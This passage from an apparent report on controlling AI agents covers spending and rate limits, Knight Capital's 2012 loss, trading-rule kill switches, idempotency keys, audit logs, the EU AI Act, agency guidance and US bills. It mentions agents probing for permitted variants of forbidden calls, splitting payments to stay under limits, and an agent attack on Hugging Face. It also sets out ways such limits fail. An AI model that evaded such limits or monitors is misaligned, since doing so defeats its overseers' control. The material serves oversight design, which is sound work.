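Lines d to f are aggregate limits, which cap the total effect of many actions. Line e catches the split timber payment at the second instalment, when the total would reach £1,920. It also holds some legitimate payments, such as two £600 invoices from the same supplier in one week. Line g is a rate limit, which caps the number of actions in a period. An agent under a rate limit can still do a lot of harm eventually, but the limit gives people time to notice. Line 7 stops an agent that keeps looking for a version of a forbidden call that the rules allow.

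Several details determine whether such limits work:

- **The period.** If a daily total resets at midnight, the agent can spend the full amount at 11:59 p.m. and again two minutes later. A total over the last 24 hours doesn't have this weakness.
- **Pending actions.** The total has to include payments that the firm has sent but the bank hasn't yet confirmed. Otherwise the agent can send hundreds before the first one counts.
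- **Copies.** If each of fifty copies may spend £1,000 a day, together they may spend £50,000. They need a shared counter, which also includes any further agents that they start.
- **Simultaneous requests.** Suppose the shared total is £19,500 and two copies each request £400 at the same moment. If the software reads the total for both before updating it, both requests pass and the total reaches £20,300. The software must check the limit and reserve the money in one indivisible step.

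A shared counter slows the agents down a little, and they all have to stop if it fails. The firm could instead divide the £20,000 in advance and give each of the fifty copies £400. No copy then needs to consult the others, but a busy one may run out while the rest have money left.

Attackers can also use limits to disrupt the firm. Someone who emails dozens of plausible small invoices could use up line g's allowance and delay the real ones. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar attack, in which borderline calls overload the slower checks that a system reserves for risky cases. Separate allowances for known and unknown suppliers would reduce the problem.

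### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its software kept repeating an action it should have stopped. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the incident in detail. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying that account.

Knight's order router, SMARS, took each customer's order and sent one or more smaller orders to the market until it had bought or sold the right number of shares. Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the router. Power Peg had used a counter to detect when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg.

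In July 2012, Knight installed new code on SMARS's eight servers. The new code used the same on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked his work. When trading opened on 1 August, the setting switched on the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. That server kept sending orders without registering that the market had already filled them.

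SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million executions in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or nearly 19,000 executions per order and about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had also unintentionally sold about $3.15 billion of shares.

Several controls could have limited the loss:

- Another part of Knight's system registered that the orders were complete, but it didn't pass this on to SMARS. No control compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.
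- The account that collected the unexplained shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. At the average pace of that morning, Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop might have acted almost at once.
- Knight's main risk monitor showed positions only after the trades and depended on people watching it. It didn't display the limits or raise automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.
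- Before the market opened, the system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Staff then suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

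Knight had received a warning ten months earlier, in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using data from a weekend test after live trading resumed, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault without asking whether it could stop erroneous orders from other systems.

### Limits that trading rules require

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), Rule 15c3-5 covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give their customers that access. The text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires controls that are reasonably designed to:

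- reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a total credit or capital limit set in advance;
- reject orders with an unreasonable price or size, whether singly or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates;
- restrict the trading systems to people and accounts that the broker has approved;
- send surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades.

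The rule requires the broker to keep direct and exclusive control of its financial limits, so a customer can't switch them off. It lets the broker decide the size of each limit. The broker knows its own business, but it may set a limit too high to have any effect.

The broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. At Knight, these requirements gave little protection. Its first review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate saying that the firm had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, which was the agency's first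 enforcement action under the rule.

The European Union's rules are more specific. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that use trading algorithms to limit the price, value and size of their orders and the number of messages they send. Firms must count every order towards these limits as soon as they send it. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff re-enables it. This automatic shutoff would suit an AI agent well, because nobody has to work out what has gone wrong before the system stops.

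A firm may override its controls to submit a blocked order only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. Risk management staff must verify the exception, and a designated person must authorise it. By contrast, an "always allow" button on an agent's approval prompt lets one approval cover later actions too.

Article 12, in the chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems*, requires a firm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order, since otherwise it could only cancel everything. According to *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, a firm can use different software for different systems, but a single decision should be enough to withdraw every order. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation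 (EU) 2017/584* (2017), exchanges must also be able to cancel unexecuted orders when there are erroneous duplicates.

Knight's orders were turning into trades so quickly that cancelling the remainder would have helped much less than blocking new ones, because cancellation can't reverse a completed trade. The furniture maker's stop switch should therefore refuse new calls from every copy of the agent, cancel payments awaiting approval, and withdraw the agents' credentials. This may leave some work half done, such as a payment not yet matched to its invoice, but the log would show a clerk where to resume.

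These rules may soon matter directly for AI agents. According to Carolan, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, several retail brokerages have launched tools that let agents trade for their clients. He notes that a firm charging per transaction has an incentive to support an agent that trades around the clock. Such a firm would also have little reason to set a strict rate limit unless a regulator required one.

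### Paying twice by accident

An action can also repeat by accident. If the connection drops after the bank has paid but before its confirmation arrives, a retry pays the supplier a second time.

A unique request key, which engineers call an idempotency key, prevents this:

1. Before the first attempt, the enforcement point creates a key for the payment, such as "invoice 2304, payment 1", and records it in the log.
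2. It sends the key to the bank with the payment request.
3. The bank makes the payment and stores the key with the result.
4. If no reply arrives, the enforcement point sends the same request with the same key.
5. The bank finds the key in its records and returns the original result without paying again.

The key has to identify the intended payment rather than the attempt to make it. If the model receives an error and makes a new tool call, badly designed software might create a new key, and the bank would treat the call as a new payment. Basing the key on the invoice number avoids this, as long as the firm can mark a second payment that it does owe. The bank should also reject a repeated key with a different amount or payee, and it has to keep old keys for longer than anyone might keep retrying.

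Many tools don't accept request keys. Before retrying with such a tool, the software should check whether the first attempt worked, for example by looking in the folder of sent emails. If it can't find out, a person should decide whether to retry. Retries also need a limit and increasing delays, because otherwise hundreds of agents could retry at once and overload a service that was just recovering.

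### Rehearsal, replay and rollback

Easy repetition also has advantages, because a firm can practise with an agent in ways that it can't with a person. Before the agent reorganises the supplier file, it can do the whole job on a copy. The accounts manager then inspects the differences and decides whether to apply them to the real file. Judging a finished result is much easier than predicting the effect of each command.

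The firm can also use the action log to test a new version of the model when the provider releases one. It gives the new version last month's invoices and returns the recorded tool results without calling the real tools. If the old version requested a £480 payment and the new one requests £4,800, the firm finds out before any money moves. The method works only while the two versions make the same requests. If the new version asks for a document that the old one never opened, the log has no result to return, and the firm needs a working copy of the tool.

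Tests can also be large enough to measure rare errors. An agent with a 0.1% rate of harmful errors has only about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 independent tests without one. A clean run of 3,000 is therefore fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 0.1%. A clean run of 100 would be very weak evidence, because an agent with that error rate would have about a 90% chance of achieving it. But the tests have to resemble the real work and differ from one another, because 3,000 near-identical invoices might not include the one format that the model misreads.

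When a test finds an error, a single correction can fix every copy of an agent, whereas a firm with fifty clerks would have to retrain all of them. A faulty correction spreads just as fast, so it makes sense to give a new version small limits at first. The European Commission expects trading firms to set cautious limits on the number, price and value of a newly deployed algorithm's orders and to watch it more closely. A designated person must authorise each deployment or substantial update.

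If the agent still damages files, the firm can restore an earlier copy. Restoring old software is riskier, as Knight found, because the old version may not be safe under current conditions. Test systems also need to be separate from live ones. Knight's $7.5 million loss came from test data that staff forgot to remove.

Some effects outside the firm can't be rehearsed or undone. An agent can rehearse the wording of an email, but it can't rehearse how a particular customer will react, and nobody can make her forget what she has read. Nor can anybody undo the leak of a medical record, an accusation published under someone's name, or an injury caused by a machine that an agent controls.

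Payments and trades are partly reversible. A bank may recover a mistaken payment if the money is still in the recipient's account. Knight could sell the shares it had bought, but only at the new market price. Its trading had already given some investors worse prices than they would otherwise have got, and others better ones. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Replaying the orders on a copy of the system beforehand could have exposed the faulty server, but not how other investors would respond.

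If an action's effects are permanent, the firm has to rely on limits and approvals beforehand. It can still delay the action, for instance by holding outgoing emails for ten minutes so that someone can cancel a batch.

### What to keep when there are millions of entries

An agent that can easily repeat actions also fills its log quickly. Suppose a large company's agents make 10 million tool calls a day. Brief log entries of 512 bytes each, the size Bindschaedler and colleagues measured for their recorder, would take up about 5 gigabytes a day, which is cheap to store. If the full contents average 50 kilobytes per call, storing them would take about 500 gigabytes a day, or 180 terabytes a year.

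A company can save space by keeping only a random sample of log entries. With a 1% sample, it has a 99% chance of losing the entry for any given harmful call. Connections between calls are even more likely to be lost. A reviewer needs both entries to spot a duplicate payment, and the chance that a 1% sample includes both is 1 in 10,000. The sample would include about four of the 400 payments of $500. An analyst could roughly estimate the total from those four, but couldn't tell who received most of the money.

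Surapani and colleagues suggest selective capture, with full records for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. This is better than random sampling, but it depends on knowing in advance which actions are risky. A single $500 payment may seem too small to need a full record, so every call needs at least a brief entry. If the company wants a random sample of full contents, it should select whole tasks instead of single calls, so that each selected sequence is complete. The counters that enforce aggregate limits must process every call before any sampling.

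People can't read millions of entries, and they can give only limited attention to even a few dozen approval prompts. The monitoring software therefore has to compare totals with limits and raise the alarm itself. It also needs testing at the highest speed the agents can reach, since Knight's monitor became inaccurate just when staff needed it.

### Adding up what an agent learns

Surapani and colleagues name "aggregation bounds" and enforcement at each call as the two main unresolved gaps in controlling what agents may do. They rated ten families of security mechanism against seven requirements. Aggregation was the only requirement that no family fully met. Two families met it partially, and eight did not meet it at all. None of the three example systems they assessed covered it either.

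The survey's finding on aggregation is about information that an agent accumulates, so it isn't evidence that nobody can stop the 400 payments. A personal assistant with access to someone's calendar, location, email and contacts, for instance, might infer an affair that no single tool revealed. The ten families don't include spending caps or rate limits, and trading firms have had to enforce total limits on orders for more than a decade. The survey therefore doesn't show that limits on money are an unsolved problem. Nor does it show that agents commonly have them, and the sample refund policy in Uchibeke's published specification, for example, left the daily limit unenforced.

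Even for information, the evidence has limits. Two of the researchers assigned the ratings independently and disagreed on nine of the 70 before reconciling them. They drew on 89 English-language sources, many of them not peer-reviewed. They say a rating of "none" means only that they found no such mechanism in those sources, so a company might have built one without publishing it.

The conclusion is still plausible, because information is much harder to add up than money. Two payments of $500 always make $1,000, but two harmless facts may together reveal nothing or a planned merger. Researchers met the same problem in the 1970s with statistical databases, where a user could work out one person's salary by combining several permitted totals. Surapani and colleagues mention limits on the number of queries as one direction for research. The furniture maker could apply a simple version by letting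 the agent open at most 50 customer files per task. That would stop it from copying the whole customer database, but it wouldn't help if the secret could be worked out from two files.

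## What do current AI rules require?

None of the laws in the table below requires a closed list of tools. From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require logs, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The cyber security agencies of five countries recommend both keeping a closed list and logging tool use, but their advice is not legally binding.

| Rule | Force | Who it covers | What to log | What a person must approve | Closed list of tools? | From |
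|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law | Providers and deployers | Events that help to spot risks and monitor the system, kept for at least six months | Some biometric matches, by two people | No | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Law | Anyone who handles personal data | No action log, but organisations must be able to show that they comply | No single actions, but it restricts serious decisions by software alone | No | May 2018 |
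| China's Cybersecurity Law | Law | Network operators | Network activity, kept for at least six months | Nothing | No | June 2017 |
| California's rules on automated decisions in employment | Law | Employers | Data that goes into and comes out of the system, kept for four years | Nothing | No | October 2025 |
| Six-agency guidance | Advice | Organisations that build, supply or run agents | Tool use, results, decisions and changes of privilege | High-impact actions, and deletion of logs | Yes, with versions | May 2026 |
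| Singapore's framework | Advice | Organisations that deploy agents | Agents' actions | High-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | Only the tools the task needs | January 2026 |

Older industry-specific rules also still apply. A US broker that lets an agent trade must keep the same records and enforce the same order limits as before. China's law likewise covers network activity whether a person or an agent causes it.

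### Logs under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to build it so that it automatically records events throughout its life. The log must help identify when the system may become dangerous or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor systems it has sold, and help the deployer monitor daily use. The provider decides which events serve these purposes. Leaving out an agent's tool calls would be hard to justify, since they're the best evidence of what it did, but the article doesn't mention call arguments, approvals or refused calls.

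The Act lists required log fields only for remote biometric identification systems, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watch list. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the software searched, which input produced a match, and who checked the result.

Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. This must be at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months would have covered Anthropic's earliest breach, which took about three months to find. It may be too short for someone who learns a year later that an agent mishandled her loan application.

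The limit to logs "under their control" matters because an agent's records are usually in several places. Suppose a bank in Lyon uses an agent to assess loan applications. The agent's provider may hold the model's inputs and outputs, the bank holds the enforcement point's log, and a credit agency has its own record of the agent's queries. The provider and the bank must each keep their part, but Articles 19 and 26 don't cover the credit agency, and nobody has to combine the records.

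Article 25 helps a little by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a tool for it. The agreement must cover the information and technical access that the provider needs. But suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, which probably excludes many of the agent tools that developers publish.

According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as employment and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission proposed the delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, because technical standards and other support weren't ready. In general, the duties will cover a system already on the market when they take effect only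 if someone later changes it significantly. Developers update agents so often that few are likely to stay exempt for long.

Two of the unfinished standards concern logs: prEN 18229-1, a European draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, and ISO/IEC 24970, an international draft on logging by AI systems. Neither was final when Help Net Security listed them. The European one matters more in law because, once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard can presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Without it, providers have to work out for themselves what Article 12 requires. Once the duties start, a large company that fails to meet them risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

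### Which agents are high-risk?

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents are AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. An agent can become high-risk in two ways. It may be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, such as software that controls a machine's emergency stop. Or its provider may intend it for a use that Annex III of the Act lists, such as:

- screening job applicants or evaluating employees;
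- assessing whether someone should get a loan or a public benefit;
- marking exams or deciding who gets a place on a course;
- keeping electricity, water or road traffic safe;
- certain work for police, border officials and courts.

An agent in one of these areas falls outside the category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task such as sorting applications by date. The exemption doesn't apply to an agent that profiles people, for instance by using their data to predict how reliable they are. The provider itself assesses whether the exemption applies and has to document its assessment.

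The furniture maker's invoice agent could lose the firm £20,000 in a day, but it isn't high-risk under the EU AI Act, because Annex III covers risks to people's rights and safety, not to a firm's money. So even if the firm were in the EU, the Act wouldn't require it to log the agent's payments.

That could change if the firm asked the same agent to shortlist carpenters for a job. Under Article 25, a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties, so the furniture maker would have to ensure the logs met Article 12. A manager could trigger these duties without noticing, by giving the agent a new instruction and access to the recruitment inbox. A closed list that ties each tool to particular tasks would make the change harder to miss.

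### Oversight and the two-person rule

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the risk of over-relying on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

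These rules don't require approval of each action. A deployer might comply by having someone watch the agent with a stop button, which would do little good if the agent had already sent a payment. Article 14 requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A regulator could perhaps argue that an agent therefore needs approval before taking irreversible actions, but the article doesn't state this explicitly.

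The Act requires confirmation in one case. When a remote biometric identification system produces a match, the deployer may not act on it until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If an agent at a football stadium identified someone in the queue as a banned fan, two members of staff would each have to check the match before anyone turned him away. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for police, border, migration and asylum work, where a false match can do especially serious harm, if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

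A second checker helps most when the two checkers make different mistakes. If each wrongly confirms half of all false matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm 25% of them. If they always make the same mistakes, for example because both are misled by the same blurred photograph, the figure stays at 50%. The rule requires them to check "separately", which discourages one from copying the other, but each may still look less carefully because a colleague will look too.

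### Does the Act fit agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act suits conventional AI much better than agents. They begin with an office vending machine that Anthropic had Claude run. Claude found products that employees wanted, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to staff who asked for them. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. The losses were trivial, but they came from a long series of decisions that people had learned to exploit, rather than from one faulty answer that a test could have caught.

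Gardhouse and colleagues trace the Act's poor fit with AI agents to three of its assumptions: that someone can define a system's boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each company involved has a clear role. An agent that adapts as it works and uses other companies' tools makes all three less likely to hold. They also find the oversight rules ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. In their view, agents widen the existing gaps in knowledge between the model's provider, the system's provider and the deployer.

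The Commission is more confident in its answers to companies' questions, where it says that agents aren't a separate category but that the Act's definitions are sufficient to cover them, so the same rules apply to them as to other AI. The Commission can also consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether to designate it as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its provider. It describes its thinking on agents as preliminary and has invited bids for work on evaluating their safety and security.

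That answer establishes that the Act applies to agents, which Gardhouse and colleagues accept, but it doesn't address their complaint that the rules work badly in practice. For logs, the complaint seems only partly right. Article 12 covers a system's whole life, so it is better suited to failures that build up slowly than a single test before sale is. The bigger weaknesses are that the logging requirement doesn't cover many agents and that several companies may each hold part of a log. A closed list would give an agent boundaries by fixing its tools and versions, which would make it more like the products the Act was designed for.

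### What the security agencies recommend

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is much closer to the two duties. The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published this guidance in May 2026. It advises organisations to restrict agents to an approved list of tools and versions, and to verify regularly that these are secure. It also advises them to log tool use, with results in a form people can read, and to run agents in isolated areas from which they can't write to the logs.

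The agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions in advance, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. They say designers or operators, never the agent, must decide which actions need approval. Software should also hold any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it, which would have stopped the insider in the agencies' firewall example.

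The agencies suggest requiring agreement among several agents for actions of moderate importance, and a person's approval as well for the most serious ones. The agents' agreement is a weaker safeguard if they all run on the same model, since copies tend to make the same mistakes.

The agencies acknowledge that thorough logging is difficult because agents produce long chains of reasoning and a lot of repetitive, loosely structured data, in which important signals are hard to find. The agencies recommend storage methods that save space without losing critical information, but don't say which methods do this. They illustrate the risks with invented scenarios and don't report tests of how well their measures work.

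The agencies' guidance isn't binding, but it could matter in court. If an agent damaged a customer's systems using an unlisted tool, the customer's lawyers could cite the guidance as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

Another recommendation is to keep a register of agents, compare it periodically with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any that aren't on it. An action log can't cover an agent that an employee has connected without telling anyone. A register is particularly useful where the law holds named people responsible, because they can hardly answer for agents they don't know exist. In 2025 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said it didn't plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, including those that make senior managers at financial firms personally accountable.

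The framework from Singapore's IMDA is also voluntary. A deployer there can choose a different approval threshold without breaching it, but must still follow the law, including Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act.

### NIST's unfinished project

The February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues is not binding and consists mostly of questions. It asks how agents can log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way, and how to tie each action to a person's authorisation so that neither can later be denied. It also asks who may see the result when an agent combines data from several sources. The planned outcome is a practical guide with examples built from commercial products. The first stage focuses on agents inside organisations and excludes those from untrusted outside sources.

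The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the outline of a conference talk by one of its authors. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, announces a summary of the comments and invites further feedback on a rolling basis. (NCCoE is the NIST centre that runs the project. It now writes "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper had "AI".)

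NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post that draws on the comments, points out that people often give an agent their own password, or run it under their own account on their own computer, which makes the log misleading. If the furniture maker's clerk did this and the agent opened the payroll file, the log would show that the clerk had opened it. Like the security agencies, NIST recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to the person or system that operates it.

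The post also warns that frequent approval prompts train users to click "allow" without thinking. It mentions approved "flight plans" for an agent's actions as one way to reduce prompts.

### United States law and the current bills

According to *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the law firm Dickinson Wright, the United States had no federal statute on liability for AI agents in November 2026. The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires intentional or knowing conduct, which is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agent was doing. Victims can also sue for negligence by arguing that the company used something risky without reasonable safeguards.

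Three bills in Congress would add duties specific to agents. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act comes closest to requiring logs and prior permission. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that Warner formally introduced it on 21 July as S. 5051, building on a June draft. Goodman (2026) explains in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that the draft would let people choose their own agent to shop or manage accounts on online platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers. The user's authorisation would have to be documented, limited in scope and revocable.

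FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* lists the duties of such an agent's provider. The provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission and keep real-time records that the user could review. It couldn't pass the user's authority to another agent without specific consent. A platform could block an agent only if the agent was unregistered, if it repeatedly enabled malicious activity or if the user withdrew consent, so the platform couldn't limit access to a closed list of agents it preferred. These duties wouldn't apply to the furniture maker's invoice agent, which doesn't act for a consumer on a large platform.

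The second bill, from Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler, would give NIST a year after enactment to write standards for agents. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. Gottheimer said the aim was to help companies identify the agents on their networks and who was behind them.

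The AI Agent Accountability Act deals with liability for hacking. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced it on 1 October 2026. As MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes it, the bill would do three things:

- apply parts of the hacking law to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking;
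- make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards;
- let federal and state attorneys general go to court to stop offenders.

MeriTalk's account mentions no duty to keep logs or restrict tools. A court might well count both as reasonable safeguards, which would give developers a reason to adopt them. But a developer's logs could show that it had reason to know about the danger, as OpenAI's would have in the weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face, so a company might prefer to record less. The words "reason to know" mean that a developer can't escape liability just by never looking. Victims would still need evidence, though, and a separate duty to keep logs would help ensure that it existed.

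The Accountability Act is far from becoming law. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that the senators had introduced it, but it hadn't become law by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright published its article. *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) describes Hawley's call for regulation as at odds with much of his party and the White House.

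The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, expects them to press for AI laws but considers the scope and timing uncertain because Republicans hold the White House. Any of the three bills that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think the states may move faster.

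Since January 2026, a company in California that develops, modifies or uses AI can't defend itself in a civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The state's employment rules require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, which would cover an agent that ranks job applicants. SB 53, the state's law on the most advanced AI models, requires the largest developers of those models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but it doesn't require them to log each action an agent takes.

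### The conflict with data protection

A log that helps an investigator can also expose private information. Under the GDPR, organisations may collect only the personal data they need for a specific purpose and keep it only as long as they need it. The UK GDPR has the same principles. If the invoice agent reads 400 emails to find one missing invoice, and the log copies them all, the furniture maker has a second copy of its customers' private messages.

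People can also ask an organisation to erase their data, but it can refuse if, for example, the law requires it to keep the data or it needs them for a legal claim. Once the AI Act's requirement to keep logs for at least six months applies, the operator of a high-risk system should have a good reason to refuse a request made within that period. The furniture maker has no such duty for its invoice agent. It would have to show that it still needed the record, perhaps to deal with a disputed payment, and that this need outweighed the person's interests.

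Timing the accounts manager's approvals to check that she reads the requests is also surveillance. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, warns employers not to use security logs to count working hours. In December 2024 it fined a property company €40,000 for excessive monitoring, including the use of software that took regular screenshots and counted pauses in typing or mouse movement as time not worked.

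The AI Act's high-risk uses include monitoring and evaluating employees. If the furniture maker used a language model to rate its managers' approvals from the log, that model could be high-risk even though the invoice agent isn't. Where the Act applies, an employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The firm could get much of the same information without using AI to evaluate its managers, by counting how many planted bad requests they caught.

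The log is also an attractive target for thieves. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that agent systems gather users' requests, company data and the secret keys for connected services in one place. NIST says people often leave such keys unprotected in logs and configuration files. A thief who found the payment tool's key in the log could use it without going through the enforcement point, so none of the firm's limits would apply.

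### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

The safest way to protect a secret is to keep it out of the log. The enforcement point can write its entry before it adds the bank credential to the call, and can remove any other text that looks like a password or key. It has to remove that text before it fingerprints the entry, because removing it later would look like tampering. Software that searches for secrets will still miss some, particularly those in an unusual format.

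Redaction also removes evidence. If the log shows only the last four digits of an account number, an investigator can't tell whether a fraudster changed the first four. To keep that evidence, the firm should log a fingerprint that depends on a secret key as well as the full number. Without the key, an ordinary computer could fingerprint all 100 million possible eight-digit British account numbers within minutes and see which one matched. With it, an authorised investigator could test whether a given account matched the entry, but a thief with only the log could not.

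Encrypting each entry with a different key, as Agent Flight Recorder can, also makes erasure possible, as long as the firm builds its hash chain from the encrypted entries. If a customer is entitled to have her data erased, the firm destroys the keys for the relevant entries and every backup of them. Nobody can then read those entries, but the chain still shows that no entry has changed or disappeared. This may not always count as erasure in law, because the encrypted data still exist and someone may one day break the encryption.

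Publishing part of a log makes mistakes harder to correct. In guidelines issued for consultation in April 2025, the European Data Protection Board advised organisations, as a general rule, to avoid putting personal data on a blockchain if doing so would conflict with data protection principles. It also warned that encrypted or fingerprinted data can still be personal data. Publishing a single root for a large batch of encrypted entries is much less risky than publishing the entries.

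The firm also needs to limit who can read the log. A technician who checks whether the software is working needs times and error codes but not the text of emails. Someone investigating a disputed payment may need the full contents of a few entries, and could ask a second person to release the keys for only those entries. The firm should record each time someone reads the contents, because staff can misuse them.

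The CNIL recommended in 2021 that organisations generally keep logs of access to personal data for six months to a year, and longer only where they can justify it. It wasn't writing about AI agents, but its range is compatible with the AI Act's six-month minimum. The furniture maker could reasonably keep the brief entries for a year, and keep longer only what it needs as evidence in a dispute.
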